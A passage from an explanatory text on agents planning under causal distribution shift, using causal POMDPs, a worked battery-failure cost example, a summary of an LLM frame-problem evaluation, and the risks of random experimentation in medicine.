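An agent that doesn't know whether it is in an old or a new causal regime can treat the regime as one more thing it can't observe directly. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) formalize this in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's version, the agent keeps a probability for each combination of state and possible shift.

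Suppose the breakdown service's agent starts with a 10% belief that its customers have the new batteries. Each car that starts on a freezing morning multiplies the odds of new batteries by 0.9425/0.8 = 1.18, and each failure multiplies them by 0.0575/0.2 = 0.29. If b is the agent's current belief in new batteries, the average costs per morning are:

- **Keep a mechanic on call:** $10
- **Don't:** $100 × (0.2 − 0.1425b), which is $20 if the batteries are certainly old and $5.75 if they are certainly new

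The second option becomes cheaper when b passes 70%. From a belief of 10%, this takes 19 successful starts in a row.

The agent can also work out whether an experiment is worth its cost. Suppose a $5 inspection would show which batteries the customers have. It has a 10% chance of saving $4.25 per freezing morning, or 42.5 cents on average, so it is worth paying for if at least 12 freezing mornings remain.

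In this example, the cost of each option is a straight line when plotted against b, and the best choice at any value of b is the option with the lower line. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that a similar pattern holds for plans of any fixed length, even when the shift is unknown. Standard planning methods rely on this property, so they still apply. The paper contains no experiments.

The shift must be one that someone specified in advance. Suppose the batteries are old, but new starter motors now start half of the cars with flat batteries. The failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8%. The agent considers only old batteries, with a 20% failure rate, and new ones, with 5.75%. On average, each morning's evidence slightly favours new batteries, so the agent will eventually become almost certain, wrongly, that the batteries are new. It will then stop paying for a mechanic, although a 10.8%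 risk still justifies one.

The method also assumes that the shift stays the same while the agent learns about it, which applies the law of inertia to the shift itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that the environment's transition probabilities never change. Under that assumption, it proves that an agent capable of reaching many long-term goals must have learned to predict its environment.

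### Could a language model suggest what to check?

A language model could supply a longer list of possible changes, because its training text covers batteries, starter motors and much else. It would then have to pick out the changes that bear on the task. Oka (2025) tested a simple form of this selection in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The model acts as a city guide and is given ten facts, such as that children are playing in the square, trains are running late and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. It has to choose a route to the library and explain which facts matter. It is then told that the path near the café is closed and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum.

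Oka gave the prompt to 13 models, five times each, without examples. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 did best with an average of 53.6, followed by ChatGPT-4o itself with 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash with 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 41.0. Several small open models scored 10 or less.

These scores suggest that by 2025 the better models could sort a short list of facts by relevance, with no examples to follow. But the test used a single prompt, and one of the contestants graded the answers, though Oka hid the models' names. There was no map, so nobody could check whether a route was the best one. The test also leaves out the hard parts of the frame problem. Dennett's robots had to find the relevant fact among everything they knew before a bomb went off, while Oka's models had ten facts to sort and no deadline. The prompt also announces the road closure, so the models did not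 have to notice it.

### When experiments are dangerous or slow

The model car learned about the real track partly by crashing into its walls, which is tolerable for a toy but not for a full-sized car. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using uniformly random moves outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

Testing by random choice is much more harmful in medicine. Suppose an agent prescribes the protective drug, which cuts the five-year risk of a heart attack in the high-marker group from 40% to 10%. If it made a tenth of these decisions by tossing a coin, about 50 of every 1,000 high-marker patients would not get the drug, causing about 15 extra heart attacks. The full results would take five years, about 200 million times as long as the car takes to check a forecast.

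Simulation is safer, but a simulator contains only the mechanisms that someone has put into it. The car had learned to drive in a simulator, and it first failed because the real track was different.

Some experiments don't need patients. A hospital can scan the same test object before and after upgrading an imaging machine and compare a model's scores, just as the breakdown service can chill batteries without stranding drivers. For a new drug, researchers usually run a randomised trial before approval, with consent and rules for stopping early. The cystic fibrosis simulation relied on such trials for ivacaftor's effects. An agent in a hospital could also use trial results, but only if it knew which patients were taking the drug.
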